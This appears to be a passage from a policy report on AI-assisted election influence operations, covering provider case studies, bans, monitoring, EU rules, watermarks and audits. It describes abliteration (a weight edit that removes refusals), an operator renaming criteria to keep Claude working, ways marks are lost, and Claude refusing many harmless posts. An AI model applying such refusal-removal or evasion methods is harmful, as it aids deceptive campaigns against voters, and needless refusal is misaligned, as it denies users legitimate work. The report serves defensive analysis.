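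Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches. Spread evenly, that would be only three or four batches per account, which is not much. But the batches had the same unusual structure on every account, so changing accounts did not hide the pattern. The program's name would also have made the activity easier to detect, if it appeared in the logs.

The Central African operation was harder to recognise from the text because most of the scripts looked like the work of an ordinary local journalist. A Russian speaker in the capital, Bangui, supplied talking points and had Claude turn them into scripts for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner Group created in 2017. The operator told Claude to remove formatting that might suggest AI had written them.

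Claude also helped manage the station's staff. It drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent", and wrote criteria for rating employees' articles. The people running the operation scored the articles against these criteria, and Claude recommended whom to keep and whom to dismiss. When Claude pointed out that the scoring was political, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and carried on. But Claude refused to name real people as militants, which the operator wanted so that security forces would act against them.

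Anthropic's investigation began with a tip from INPACT and its project All Eyes on Wagner, which investigates Wagner's activities. The researchers' reporting also confirmed who was involved. A classifier might have flagged the request to name militants, but it would have had little basis for flagging a radio script about France without information about who owned the station.

### Bans and what follows them

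Banning an account is the quickest response, but published ban totals reveal little about elections. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 11.4 million banned accounts from January to June, nearly eight times the 1.45 million that the January edition reported for the previous half-year. The totals cover every kind of violation, including use from countries where Claude is not available, and Anthropic does not say how many bans concerned elections.

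About 398,000 of the banned users appealed, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, or roughly one in ten of those appealed. Most banned users never appealed, so this figure doesn't measure the share of all bans that were wrong. Losing an account in the last week of a campaign harms a candidate's office even if the appeal succeeds later. A provider could limit this harm by giving election-related appeals a deadline of a day or so before the vote.

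Some operations can continue after a provider bans their accounts. The Bangladeshi operator had a second program that queued videos on YouTube a month ahead, so banning the Claude accounts would not have removed the videos already queued. Anthropic expected the operator to open new accounts, so it wrote rules to detect the operation's patterns of activity as well as blocking the old accounts.

When material has already left its systems, a provider can share indicators, such as web addresses, account names and technical identifiers, that help others recognise the same operation. For the French network, Anthropic published the identifier of the shared deployment and a sample of the sites. Anthropic also received a tip from OpenAI about a returning operator in Kenya, who turned out to be using Claude to write batches of exactly 50 tweets that posed as spontaneous support for the government's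 side.

Publishing too much detail would help operators, since anyone who learns that batches of 15 headlines are suspicious can ask for 14. It makes sense to publish the web addresses, which outsiders can check, and share finer behavioural patterns privately.

### Studying conversations without reading them

A provider can learn some things about election use without staff reading individual conversations. Anthropic's Clio system has a model summarise conversations, groups similar ones, and shows analysts descriptions of the groups. *Clio* (2024) describes using it to find coordinated misuse that is invisible in single conversations, to look for unexpected problems before major world events, and to find subjects that existing classifiers flag too often or too rarely. The last use matters for over-refusal. If a classifier kept flagging questions about how to vote from abroad, analysts would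 see those questions as a group without looking up who asked them. The published results leave out business customers.

Clio's privacy protections are rules of thumb. According to *Urania* (2025), they combine a loose version of hiding each person in a group with a model that judges whether a summary reveals too much. Such summaries can still leak private information, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how to extract it.

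Urania offers a formal guarantee called differential privacy. Let *D* and *D′* be two sets of conversations that differ in one record, and let *M* be the procedure that produces the summaries. For every set *S* of possible results, the procedure must satisfy:

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* · Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

Here *ε* and *δ* are small numbers that set how strong the protection is. If *ε* is 0.1 and *δ* is negligible, adding one person's record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. An outsider who sees the summaries therefore learns almost nothing about whether that record was included. Google used this method in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) to study what people ask its image generator to make, without looking at individual images or conversations.

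Differential privacy protects propagandists as well as voters. If the guarantee covers everything one user does, it hides a lone propagandist's hundred conversations by design, and the added noise may also hide a group of 29 accounts. The method therefore suits questions about large numbers of people, such as whether requests for fake ballots have doubled since September. To find the person in Gaibandha, a provider needs records it can trace to accounts, with strict limits on who may open them.

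Providers could reasonably start with aggregate analysis, then use automated summaries to review suspicious accounts, and let a person read conversations only after several signals suggest misuse. Sumers and colleagues note that Anthropic already applies the same access rules to account summaries as to the original conversations. This is sensible because a summary of someone's political questions can reveal as much as the questions themselves.

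### What to add before an election

Anthropic uses classifiers and a threat intelligence team to monitor for election misuse, and OpenAI has investigators who look for covert influence operations. Both companies do this all year. An election adds a deadline and many more political conversations, most of them legitimate.

Providers first need staff. If each of the 10,099 flags in the earlier example took ten minutes to review, one person would need about 42 weeks to review them all. Three or four people could do it in three months, but if half the flags arrived in the final week, the provider would need 21 people that week. *The Shortlist* (2024), by the US nonprofit Protect Democracy, recommends that companies have election teams in place at least six months before the vote and plan extra capacity for the peaks. It also recommends recording in advance who makes which decision, because teams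 will face situations they haven't rehearsed.

Reviewers need to know the local language and politics. A Bengali speaker can see that a story about an opponent's Taliban-style plans is a smear, while someone reading a machine translation may take it for news. Providers should also measure their classifiers separately in each language voters use, because a classifier with a 99% catch rate in English might have a rate of only 60% in Bengali.

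Election authorities need a direct line to the provider. The county clerk may learn of the false notice about flooded polling places at nine in the morning, when confused residents start to call. If the clerk can send the wording to a provider's duty officer, the provider can search its recent outputs for the same phrases, find the account, and check whether that account has written notices for other counties. Without such a line, the clerk would have to use a general support form. OpenAI is in contact with the national associations of US state election officials, but it describes that contact as briefing them on cybersecurity.

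Providers should retest their monitoring after every change to the model or its system prompt. A new model may phrase things differently from the examples a classifier was trained on, or help with requests the old one refused. To retest, providers can replay requests from past operations in several languages and across several accounts, mixed with legitimate campaign work. Anthropic has promised to keep testing its detection during the election cycle but has published no results.

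### How to measure monitoring

Companies publish success rates for refusals but mostly describe their monitoring through selected cases. Three measures would make it easier to judge.

Three measures help show how well a provider monitors use after release. The first is time to detection, counted from an operation's first prohibited request to the moment the provider identifies it. Counting from the first flag would leave out the weeks before it. The second is the share of operations that outsiders found before the provider did. The third is how much an operation produced before the provider banned it, because an operator using a fast program can produce more in a day than someone typing slowly can in a month.

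Anthropic's September report contains some of this information for the three cases.

| Operation | First lead | Known output before the ban | Category on the Breakout Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| French network of news sites | Anthropic's own investigations | At least 8,913 articles | 2 |
| Bangladeshi fake news | Anthropic's own investigations | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | 3 |
| Central African radio station | Outside tip | Not given, but the station broadcast daily | 4 |

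Anthropic does not say how long it took to detect any of them. Its report covers accounts it acted against from December 2025 onwards, so the French network apparently kept its access for at least eleven weeks after the three-minute burst of articles in September. Anthropic says it disrupted the network early, which is fair when judged by audience but not by output, because the network had already produced nearly 9,000 articles.

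The provider learned of two of the report's nine influence operations, the Central African and Kenyan ones, through outside tips. The Central African operation reached the widest audience of the three in the table, which suggests that the provider's own signals may miss some of the operations that matter most. But nine selected cases are too few to establish a pattern, and a high share of cases found through tips can also mean that a company works well with outsiders.

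A provider can use outside discoveries to estimate how much misuse it misses. Suppose independent researchers find ten operations that used its model, and the provider had already caught six of them. That suggests it catches about 60%, so if it has caught 30 operations altogether, the true total would be around 50. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. The method overstates the catch rate if the provider and the researchers tend to notice the same conspicuous operations, which is likely. Planted test campaigns can provide a second check.

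A company could shorten its time to detection by banning every account at the first flag. It should therefore also publish how many election-related bans it overturned and how long those users waited for reinstatement.

### Would an influence operation be a reportable incident?

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. In November 2025 the Commission published a form for these reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

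The Code of Practice by Samwald and colleagues sets the deadlines for incident reports from companies that signed it. The first report is due two days after the company learns that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for certain violations of fundamental rights. The report covers the dates, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events and the company's response. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report, with an analysis of the cause, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

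An election operation would usually have to qualify under the Act's fundamental rights clause, which covers "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". The clause's scope is unclear. The closest guidance is the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which deals with high-risk systems and expressly excludes general-purpose models. It limits the clause to violations that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale. One of its examples is a recruitment system that rejects people because of their ethnicity or gender.

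The draft mentions "the functioning of democratic institutions" as an interest that a violation can harm, but it does so when explaining violations that affect several EU countries, which providers must report within two days. That shorter deadline applies only to events that already qualify as serious incidents.

On this reading, the strongest case would be a voter-profiling platform like the one aimed at Malaysia, if someone used it in an EU country. Sorting millions of voters by religion or political opinion without a legal basis would violate the GDPR, which exists to protect a fundamental right. Seventy fake news sites would be a weaker case, because inventing a reporter does not obviously violate an EU obligation that protects fundamental rights. False voting instructions fall somewhere in between, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees the right to vote in European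 and municipal elections but has no similar article for national ones.

A serious incident also requires harm that the model led to, directly or indirectly. If a provider stops an operation before it finds an audience, the event is at most a near miss, which the Code defines as a serious incident that could have happened but did not. Signatories must consider near misses in their own risk assessments, but must report to the AI Office only those connected to an actual incident. Many of the operations that Anthropic and OpenAI have described would probably never reach the regulator this way.

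Even when a company must report an operation, the report could reach the regulator too late. If the company discovers the operation eleven days before a vote and uses the full 15 days, the AI Office will hear about it four days after the polls close. For the last month of a campaign, the office could instead ask signatories to report within two days any covert operation aimed at an EU election, whether or not it has caused harm. The draft guidance warns against flooding authorities with reports that need no action, so such a rule should cover only operations that a person has investigated and confirmed, not the thousands of automated flags.

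## What can be tracked outside the provider's systems

Anthropic acknowledges that it loses sight of an influence operation when the operation goes live. The developer of an open-weight model may see nothing at any stage. To follow an operation further, investigators need marks in the content, data on the accounts that spread it, or outside observers of the election.

### What testing can do for open-weight models

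Users can remove an open-weight model's refusals by retraining it on examples in which it complies with harmful requests. They can also use a method called abliteration. The user runs the model on prompts it refuses and prompts it answers, and averages the difference in the model's internal activity. This gives a direction *r*, scaled to length 1, that corresponds to refusing. The user then replaces each relevant weight matrix *W* with

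*W′* = *W* − *r r*ᵀ*W*

so that the matrix no longer produces activity in that direction. The model then refuses far less often but keeps most of its other abilities.

A high refusal score for an open-weight model is weak evidence about what a determined operator could do with it, because the operator can remove the refusals. It is more useful to test the model without its safeguards, for instance in a simulated campaign like Anthropic's. If that version is much more capable than the open models people can already download, the developer can keep the weights private or start with hosted access and watch for misuse. The developer has to decide before release, because nobody can recall a model once it has been widely copied. Testers can also measure how much work it takes to remove the refusals and how much doing so reduces the model's abilities.

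Refusals still have some value in open-weight models. Many people use these models through a hosting company, which can keep the safeguards in place and monitor accounts. Some operators will also not bother to modify the model.

Current open models are good enough for much of this work. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V4-Pro with open weights on 24 April 2026, and The Cipher Brief's *The Last Undefended Perimeter* describes it as nearly matching American frontier models. Much smaller models can write convincing personas. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) tested four models that run on ordinary hardware. Each played eight political characters, such as an aggressive far-left one, in 180 Reddit discussions. The characters' design affected the 11,520 replies more than the choice of model did. When the models answered a counter-argument, they kept more closely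 to the assigned ideology and wrote more extreme content. But one of the four models also graded all the replies, including its own, and the experiment did not test whether the replies persuaded anyone.

Models' willingness to help with information operations varies more than their ability to do so. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models to turn claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed sources into social media posts. They counted how often each model repeated a claim or made it more harmful. As a control, they asked for posts about harmless political facts.

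| Model | Access | Spread the state-backed claim | Wrote the harmless post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Hosted | 10% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Hosted | 45% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open weights | 62% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Hosted | 64% | 98% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open weights | 67% | 91% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Open weights | 78% | 97% |
| Ministral 14B | Open weights | 91% | 96% |

The open models in the table mostly complied more often, but Google's hosted Gemini complied about as often as DeepSeek's model. Simply asking for a post worked better than using an elaborate pretext. An operator who wants this kind of post may therefore not need to download a model or remove its refusals. Claude's low figure partly reflects general caution, since it also failed to write many of the harmless posts. All the prompts were in English, and Quelle and colleagues expect models to comply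 more often in other languages.

Test results also depend on which models the testers choose. *Beyond Spam Bots*, from NATO StratCom COE, a research centre that advises NATO on communications, reports vulnerability scores from 5.75% to 80% across eight models.

### How provenance marks work

Images can carry signed metadata, an invisible watermark, or both. The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group.

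1. The image generator writes a record of which tool made the picture and when, and notes that the picture is AI-generated.
2. It computes a hash of the picture, which is a long number that changes if anyone alters even one pixel.
3. It signs the record and the hash with a secret key and attaches them to the file.
4. Anyone with the right software can recompute the hash and check the signature against the company's public certificate.

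The signature makes the record hard to forge, but the record can still be lost. A screenshot creates a new file without it, many platforms and messaging apps strip metadata from uploads, and anyone can delete it on purpose.

Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark is part of the picture itself. One neural network changes the pixels too slightly for people to notice, and another detects the pattern. A watermark carries less information than metadata but is harder to lose. Heavy editing can still damage it, as can having a different image model redraw the picture.

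In 2026 OpenAI added SynthID watermarks to images made with its tools, which already carried C2PA metadata. It also previewed a public website that checks a picture for both. OpenAI says SynthID can survive screenshots and other changes but gives no figures for how often. An election office therefore can't estimate how many fakes would still carry a mark when voters saw them. The National Democratic Institute's *Synthetic Voices, Real Voters*, a guide for election observers, warns that companies' tools sometimes fail to detect the companies' own content.

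#### Why text is harder to mark

A text watermark works through word choice. In a simple version, a secret key divides the possible next words into two random halves, and the model slightly favours one half. Ordinary text contains about 50% favoured words. Suppose marked text contains 60%. A marked 400-word article would then have 240 favoured words, and only about one unmarked article in 25,000 would reach that number by chance. A marked 50-word post would have 30, which about one unmarked post in ten would reach. A detector strict enough to avoid false accusations would therefore miss most short marked posts. Translating or rewording the text also removes much of the mark.

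A text watermark is much easier to detect if a platform already suspects that certain accounts belong together, because it can group their posts and test them as one sample. Forty posts of 50 words contain 2,000 words, and it would be almost impossible for 1,200 of them to be words the watermark favours by chance. The platform would still need the provider's key or help to run the test. OpenAI's announcement of SynthID covers only images.

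#### The AI Act's marking duty

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, systems placed on the market from 2 August 2026 had to comply immediately, and older systems had until 2 December 2026. So in the last weeks before the American midterms, a new image generator had to mark its output in the EU, while one already on the market before August did not yet have to.

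The marking duty has gaps that matter for elections. The Act exempts systems to the extent that they help with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input. That exemption might cover polishing an Iranian operator's English. The duty also covers open-source systems, but someone who runs a model on their own computer can often delete the code that adds the mark.

Marks also do little for voters unless platforms display them. The National Democratic Institute's guide describes a June 2025 study of TikTok and Instagram in Spain, Germany and Poland by the research group AI Forensics. The platforms labelled too little of the AI content, and the labels they did add were not obvious to users.

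#### Why a missing mark proves nothing

A picture without a mark may be a genuine photograph, an AI image from a tool that adds no marks, or a fake that lost its mark when somebody took a screenshot of it. Suppose 1,000 pictures about an election are circulating and 100 of them are AI fakes. If half the fakes come from tools that add marks, and half of those lose them, a checker will find marks on 25 pictures. The other 975 include 75 fakes, so finding no mark lowers the chance that a picture is fake only from 10% to 7.7%.

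OpenAI's checking website is even more limited, because it detects only images from OpenAI's own tools. A voter who uploads the false notice about flooded polling places and finds no mark might wrongly conclude that the notice is real.

People can also mistake honest images for deceptive ones. Some news organisations and public bodies sign their genuine pictures with C2PA metadata, but a photograph without such a signature may still be genuine. An AI mark doesn't prove deception either, since a candidate may have used AI openly in an advertisement. Someone could also run a genuine, embarrassing photograph through an AI editor to give it a mark, then dismiss it as a fake. The guide calls the benefit that politicians get from such doubts the "liar's dividend".

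### What platforms can see

A social network has records of when each account was created, which accounts share a device or internet address, and how many people viewed a post. These data matter because the posts themselves may look ordinary. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *IO Factory* that accounts can write in different voices at different times and still promote the same story. The researchers look for coordination, division of roles, and changes in behaviour after feedback.

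Olejnik and colleagues built a simulated social network with up to 100,000 AI agents. The simulation records separately that a post exists, that it appears in someone's feed, and that the person encounters it. It then compares the simulated population's beliefs with those in a matching run without the operators. The simulation is therefore useful for rehearsing detection, but Olejnik and colleagues do not treat its results as estimates of real persuasion.

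Outsiders can find some networks without help from any AI provider. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), by the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, describes a Russian operation, also known as Storm-1516, that set up more than 300 websites in 2025. The company found 35 sites aimed at Americans that had been registered on the same day, almost certainly on the same server. It also saw two influencers post a story about Moldova's election in identical words within 20 minutes of each other.

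Researchers at Clemson University tracked the same operation's false stories about Ukraine's president through social media and into Google searches (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*). Searches are a better sign of interest than view counts, because a person who looks up a story has at least noticed it. They are also a suitable measure of the operation's success, since its aim is usually to change what people talk about rather than what they believe. Jackson and Hendrix also discussed X's removal of a network of 200,000 accounts. A provider might see some of the prompts behind such a network, but only the platform can remove the accounts.

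#### What each could pass to the other

Anthropic and OpenAI already share some indicators from the operations they stop. A fuller exchange would go in both directions.

| From | What to pass on | What the recipient could do |
|---|---|---|
| Provider to platform | Fingerprints of text and images from a banned account, web addresses, fake account names | Find copies, the accounts that posted them, and other accounts linked to those |
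| Provider to platform | Access to its watermark detector | Label marked images even when the metadata is gone |
| Platform to provider | Posts from a suspected network, with the times they appeared | Search recent outputs for the same wording and find the user |
| Platform to provider | How many real people saw the posts | Decide which investigations are most urgent |
| Either, to other AI companies | Confirmed false stories | Stop chatbots from repeating them |

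Fingerprints should tolerate small changes, because an exact hash no longer matches after someone crops the picture. Companies should share users' details only after a person has confirmed the operation, since a false match could expose an ordinary voter's political opinions.

The last row applies to a case from just before the midterms. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared online that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes the video as Russia-linked and likely AI-generated, and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its false claims. The companies could have corrected those answers without knowing whether the video was made with AI or which model was used.

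### What citizen observers can add

In many countries, nonpartisan groups of citizens observe the elections. The National Democratic Institute, an American organisation that supports democracy abroad, published a guide for these groups in January 2026. It advises them to choose a few platforms and types of account to monitor in advance instead of trying to record everything.

For each item they find, observers note the following.

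- The type of content. The guide distinguishes deepfakes, campaign material, fake accounts and "slop", meaning low-quality AI content in large amounts.
- The medium, such as video or audio, and whether it carries an AI label.
- The apparent intent, such as deception or persuasion.
- The possible harm to the election, such as misinforming voters or undermining trust in the process.

Researchers collect posts with their own software or with commercial monitoring tools, which are becoming expensive. On TikTok, many have to look through posts by hand.

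#### Confirming that content is AI-made

Observers can look for visual errors, such as mismatched shadows or garbled text, but these become rarer as image generators improve. Detection software usually gives a probability that an image is AI-generated, and two programs may give different results for the same image. The National Democratic Institute therefore recommends combining these methods with ordinary investigation.

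Observers first identify the account that originally posted the content, then check what else it posts and whether it could plausibly have such material. The guide applies this to videos of Burkina Faso's military leader, Ibrahim Traoré, in combat and announcing imaginary trade deals. The accounts that posted them did not belong to news organisations and would have had no access to such footage. Observers then ask whether the event makes sense, and check it with witnesses, public calendars or the news agency whose logo appears on screen.

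These checks are better at showing that a story is false than at showing that AI made it. Voters usually need to know only that the story is false. A call to the county clerk would expose the flood notice whether or not AI was used to make it. But observers reporting how much AI contributed to deception should count false content of unknown origin separately, or they will overcount AI fakes.

#### Judging the effect

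The guide suggests looking at likes, shares and comments, who follows the account, when posts appeared, and whether the content spread to other platforms. Timing mattered in Ireland in October 2025, when an AI video showing the presidential candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race circulated before the vote.

Public counts are easy to manipulate, however. The platform aimed at Malaysia let users order artificial views, which an observer outside X could mistake for a real audience. Even accurate counts measure exposure, not votes. Field observers can report which stories people in their area repeat. A group could get a firmer estimate by asking a random sample of voters whether they saw a particular claim and believed it.

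Most monitoring covers only public accounts, so it misses stories that spread through WhatsApp and other private messaging services. The guide recommends that groups state such limits when they publish. What observers can track also depends on how much data platforms share with outsiders. When the guide was published, the institute had not yet seen generative AI used systematically in a way that changed an election's outcome.

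### Do provider duties merely move the misuse?

If providers have to refuse, monitor and report, operators may switch to models that nobody monitors. Olejnik argues that covert operations can't safely depend on a company's servers, because its staff may discover their aims and cut them off. He wants defenders to focus on detecting campaigns and their coordination instead of restricting access to models. On this view, strict duties for providers mostly inconvenience honest users, and serious operators no longer appear in the providers' records.

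CopyCop is the best evidence for this view. Recorded Future concluded that the network very likely generates its articles with uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 on its own servers, which Russian military intelligence reportedly helped pay for. John Mark Dougan, the American in Moscow who very likely runs the sites, complained in January 2025 that Western models were too biased to promote Russian news. The evidence from China is weaker. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) described leaked documents suggesting that the technology company GoLaxy used DeepSeek's open reasoning model to create fake personas. GoLaxy disputes the claims.

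Many operators still choose hosted models. All nine influence operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report used Claude, and OpenAI found Russian and Iranian operators on ChatGPT a month later. Some of these operators used VPNs to get around a block on their country, although they could have downloaded an open model. OpenAI's returning Kenyan operator also turned up on Claude, another monitored service. Olejnik wrote in 2025 that nobody had confirmed a significant state operation using a hosted model, but Anthropic has since described several.

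An operator who runs a model privately needs servers and technical skill, and removing the model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions. CopyCop published at least one article that still contained the model's reply to its instructions, including a mention of its "knowledge cutoff of January 2023". Recorded Future thinks the uncensored models probably make such mistakes more likely. These mistakes help investigators recognise the network, so driving operators to uncensored models can make some operations easier to find.

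Despite using the weaker model, CopyCop regularly gets its stories to Categories 3 and 4 on the Breakout Scale, higher than most of the operations Anthropic caught. Much of that reach comes from influencers and staged videos, while the AI-written articles mainly make its websites look like real news outlets. Better refusals by ChatGPT or Claude would have done little to stop the influencers and videos or the articles.

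None of this shows what share of operators has switched. Providers' reports include only people who used their services, while researchers tend to identify a private model only when its user makes a mistake. To measure displacement, someone would have to follow operators after a ban and record whether they stopped, moved to another hosted model or set up their own. Providers could help by publishing what they know about each banned operation six months after the ban.

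The present evidence supports duties for providers, because state-backed operators still use hosted models, as do small ones like the person with 29 accounts in Bangladesh. But a fall in misuse at one company doesn't show that misuse has fallen overall. To tell whether it has, regulators would need platform data and outside monitoring, which can find a network whatever model it uses.

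## How regulators and outsiders can verify compliance

Suppose a company announces in September that it has red-teamed its chatbot for a November election and that the model refused 99% of harmful requests. The announcement contains four separate claims.

- The company did the testing.
- The testing covered the misuses that matter in this election.
- The 99% figure is true.
- The model that voters will use in November still behaves like the one the company tested.

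Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. A company might run a careful test in English for a country that votes in Spanish, or publish a correct score for a version it replaced in October. A checker therefore has to identify which claim each piece of evidence supports.

### Evidence from weak to strong

The table ranks eight kinds of evidence by how hard it would be for a company with poor safeguards to produce a good result.

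| Evidence | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | What the company promises | That the company kept the promise |
| Internal documents | When testing took place, who did it and which misuses they tried | That the records are complete and the grading was fair |
| Published test set | Which misuses and languages the test covers | How the model handles other prompts |
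| Repetition by outsiders | Whether the current public product gets the reported score | Whether the company trained the model on those prompts |
| Private prompts | A failure rate on requests the company could not prepare for | What an operator could achieve over several weeks |
| Access to the safeguard-free version | What the model can do for someone who gets past its refusals | How often people get past them |
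| Sampled logs, under confidentiality | How the model and the classifiers treated real users | Misuse on other services or in deleted conversations |
| Planted test campaign | Whether the provider detects a realistic operation, and how fast | Whether it would detect a very different operation |

Different compliance claims can require different evidence. A planted campaign tests whether a provider catches fake personas, but not whether its chatbot gives the right polling hours. Checking the chatbot's answers requires only ordinary accounts and an answer key, as outside tests in Brazil showed.

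Internal documents are more useful if they include raw results. The Code of Practice by Samwald and colleagues requires signatories to give the AI Office at least five random samples of prompts and answers from each relevant test. Five samples show roughly what the testers asked but are too few to check the grading. If the company graded 10% of the answers wrongly, there would be a 59% chance that five random samples included no wrongly graded answer. With 50 samples, that chance falls to about 0.5%. The AI Office may ask for more samples, and it should do so for election tests.

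A modest number of private prompts can expose a serious problem. If a model gives a harmful answer to 2% of such prompts, 100 independent prompts have about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of producing at least one harmful answer.

A single failure disproves a company's claim only if the company claimed a perfect score. Suppose it claimed a failure rate of 0.1%. If that were true, a tester would see two or more failures in 100 prompts less than 0.5% of the time, so two failures are good evidence against the claim. But a model that actually fails 2% of the time would produce two or more failures in only about 60% of such tests. With 300 prompts and a threshold of three failures, the tester would catch the false claim about 94% of the time and would still be very unlikely to reject a true one.

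Samples of real conversations need a different design because misuse is rare. If 100 of 10 million election conversations are malicious, a random sample of 10,000 will probably contain none of them. Reviewers looking for missed misuse should instead sample conversations that the classifier scored just below its threshold, and accounts with one or two flags. A random sample works well for measuring over-refusal. If the model wrongly refuses 1% of legitimate requests, a sample of 10,000 conversations would include about 100 wrong refusals.

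### Planted test campaigns

In a planted test campaign, an independent tester imitates an influence operation to see whether the provider notices. A few people at the provider, such as a senior lawyer, know about the test, but the detection team does not.

1. The tester copies the methods of a documented operation, such as the Bangladeshi one with 29 accounts, and changes enough details that rules written for that case will not catch it.
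2. The tester opens accounts and requests material at a realistic pace for several weeks. The material concerns a real election, because an invented candidate would give the test away, but the tester never publishes it.
3. Another team imitates a lawful campaign in which many volunteers use the same template. If the provider bans those accounts too, its detection is too crude.
4. The test stops when the provider bans the accounts or when an agreed period ends. The informed staff make sure that nobody passes the test accounts to other companies as a real threat.
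5. The tester reports how long detection took, how much the model had produced by then, and how many of the accounts the provider linked.

A handful of campaigns gives only a rough estimate of the provider's catch rate. If the provider catches six out of ten, its true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Even if it catches all ten, its true rate could be as low as 69%. The details of each miss are more useful because they show whether the classifier failed, the accounts looked unrelated, or a reviewer saw the evidence and dismissed it.

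The tester needs written permission, since running fake accounts usually breaks a provider's rules. Signatories to the Code promise not to retaliate legally or technically against independent external evaluators. But a ban is the right response to a planted campaign, so the agreement would have to let the provider ban the test accounts while protecting the tester's other accounts and right to publish.

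### What auditors have done so far

Article 37 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires designated platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets detailed rules for these audits. The auditor must reach a "high, but not absolute" level of confidence and rate compliance with each duty as positive, positive with comments, or negative. The company must provide data, staff to answer questions, and access to its algorithms and testing environments, and must not influence the auditor's methods.

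An auditor with that access could try private prompts on ChatGPT or check a sample of its logs. Auditors of social networks and search engines have been much less ambitious.

In the first round of audit reports, published at the end of 2024, EY gave no conclusion on whether Facebook had properly assessed and reduced its systemic risks, which include risks to elections, and KPMG gave none for TikTok. The auditors said the Commission was already investigating the companies and might have evidence they had not seen. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found no legal basis for these gaps and argued that an audit is especially relevant where a regulator already suspects a violation.

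In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert (2025) reviewed all 19 first-round audit reports. Auditors who reached conclusions on systemic risk typically confirmed that the company had documented its risk assessment and linked the risks to countermeasures. They did not usually judge whether it had found the right risks.

EY's contract with Meta stated that EY would not give opinions on how to interpret the law, so EY relied on the legal text and Meta's own definitions. If a provider defined adequate election testing as one afternoon of prompts, an auditor working this way could confirm that the testing took place without judging whether it was enough.

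Several auditors also declined to give an opinion on how algorithms work. In its report on YouTube, EY gave no opinion on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". This leaves out the system that recommends videos, and the same exclusion in an audit of ChatGPT would leave out nearly the whole service.

X had the toughest audit. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, reached negative conclusions on systemic risk even though the Commission's investigation was still open. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations and then hired another firm, BDO, which gave no conclusions on the matters the Commission was investigating.

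KPMG (2026), itself an auditor under the Act, reported that negative opinions fell from 11% to 6% between the first and second rounds and called this a steady improvement. Companies may have improved, but the drop could also reflect more lenient auditing, and the figures alone can't show which. X had replaced its critical auditor between the two rounds.

Auditors can verify little from the companies' own reports. *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), a review by the European civil society networks Liberties and EPD, examined the reports large platforms published in November 2025 on risks to civic debate and elections. The companies listed many countermeasures but gave no baselines or measurable results, so the effectiveness of those measures was "largely unverifiable".

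The newest reports deal more with generative AI but can have the same weakness. TikTok labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). Without an estimate of all the AI content on TikTok, nobody can tell whether the company labelled nearly all of it or a tenth.

Audits are also slow. The first designated services came under the Act in August 2023, and their first audit reports appeared about 15 months later. On the same schedule, the first public audit of ChatGPT would appear around April 2028, a year after France's presidential election.

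### Data access and the fine on X

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers request information that is already public on a service, such as posts and view counts. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data to study systemic risks and the measures against them.

Outsiders can learn little about a chatbot from public data, because its conversations are private. Vetted researchers might ask OpenAI how often ChatGPT refused election questions in each language, or how many accounts the company banned for covert campaigning. OpenAI could supply these counts without revealing who asked what.

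On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for three violations of the Act's transparency rules. SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) lists them as the misleading design of X's paid "blue tick", the lack of transparency in its advertising archive, and its failure to give researchers access to public data. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* adds that X's application procedure was full of obstacles, and that the restrictions undermined research into several systemic risks in the EU. X had 90 working days to fix the problems with the archive and data access.

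The decision suggests that duties to give researchers data are easier to enforce than duties to reduce risk. To prove an access violation, a regulator mainly has to show that researchers were entitled to data and could not get it, without first defining how much election risk is acceptable. The decision made no finding about X's handling of election risk, which the Commission was still investigating when Albert wrote later that month.

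The case took two years from the opening of proceedings to the fine, so researchers can't rely on enforcement to get them data during a campaign. They should apply for access long before the campaign starts.

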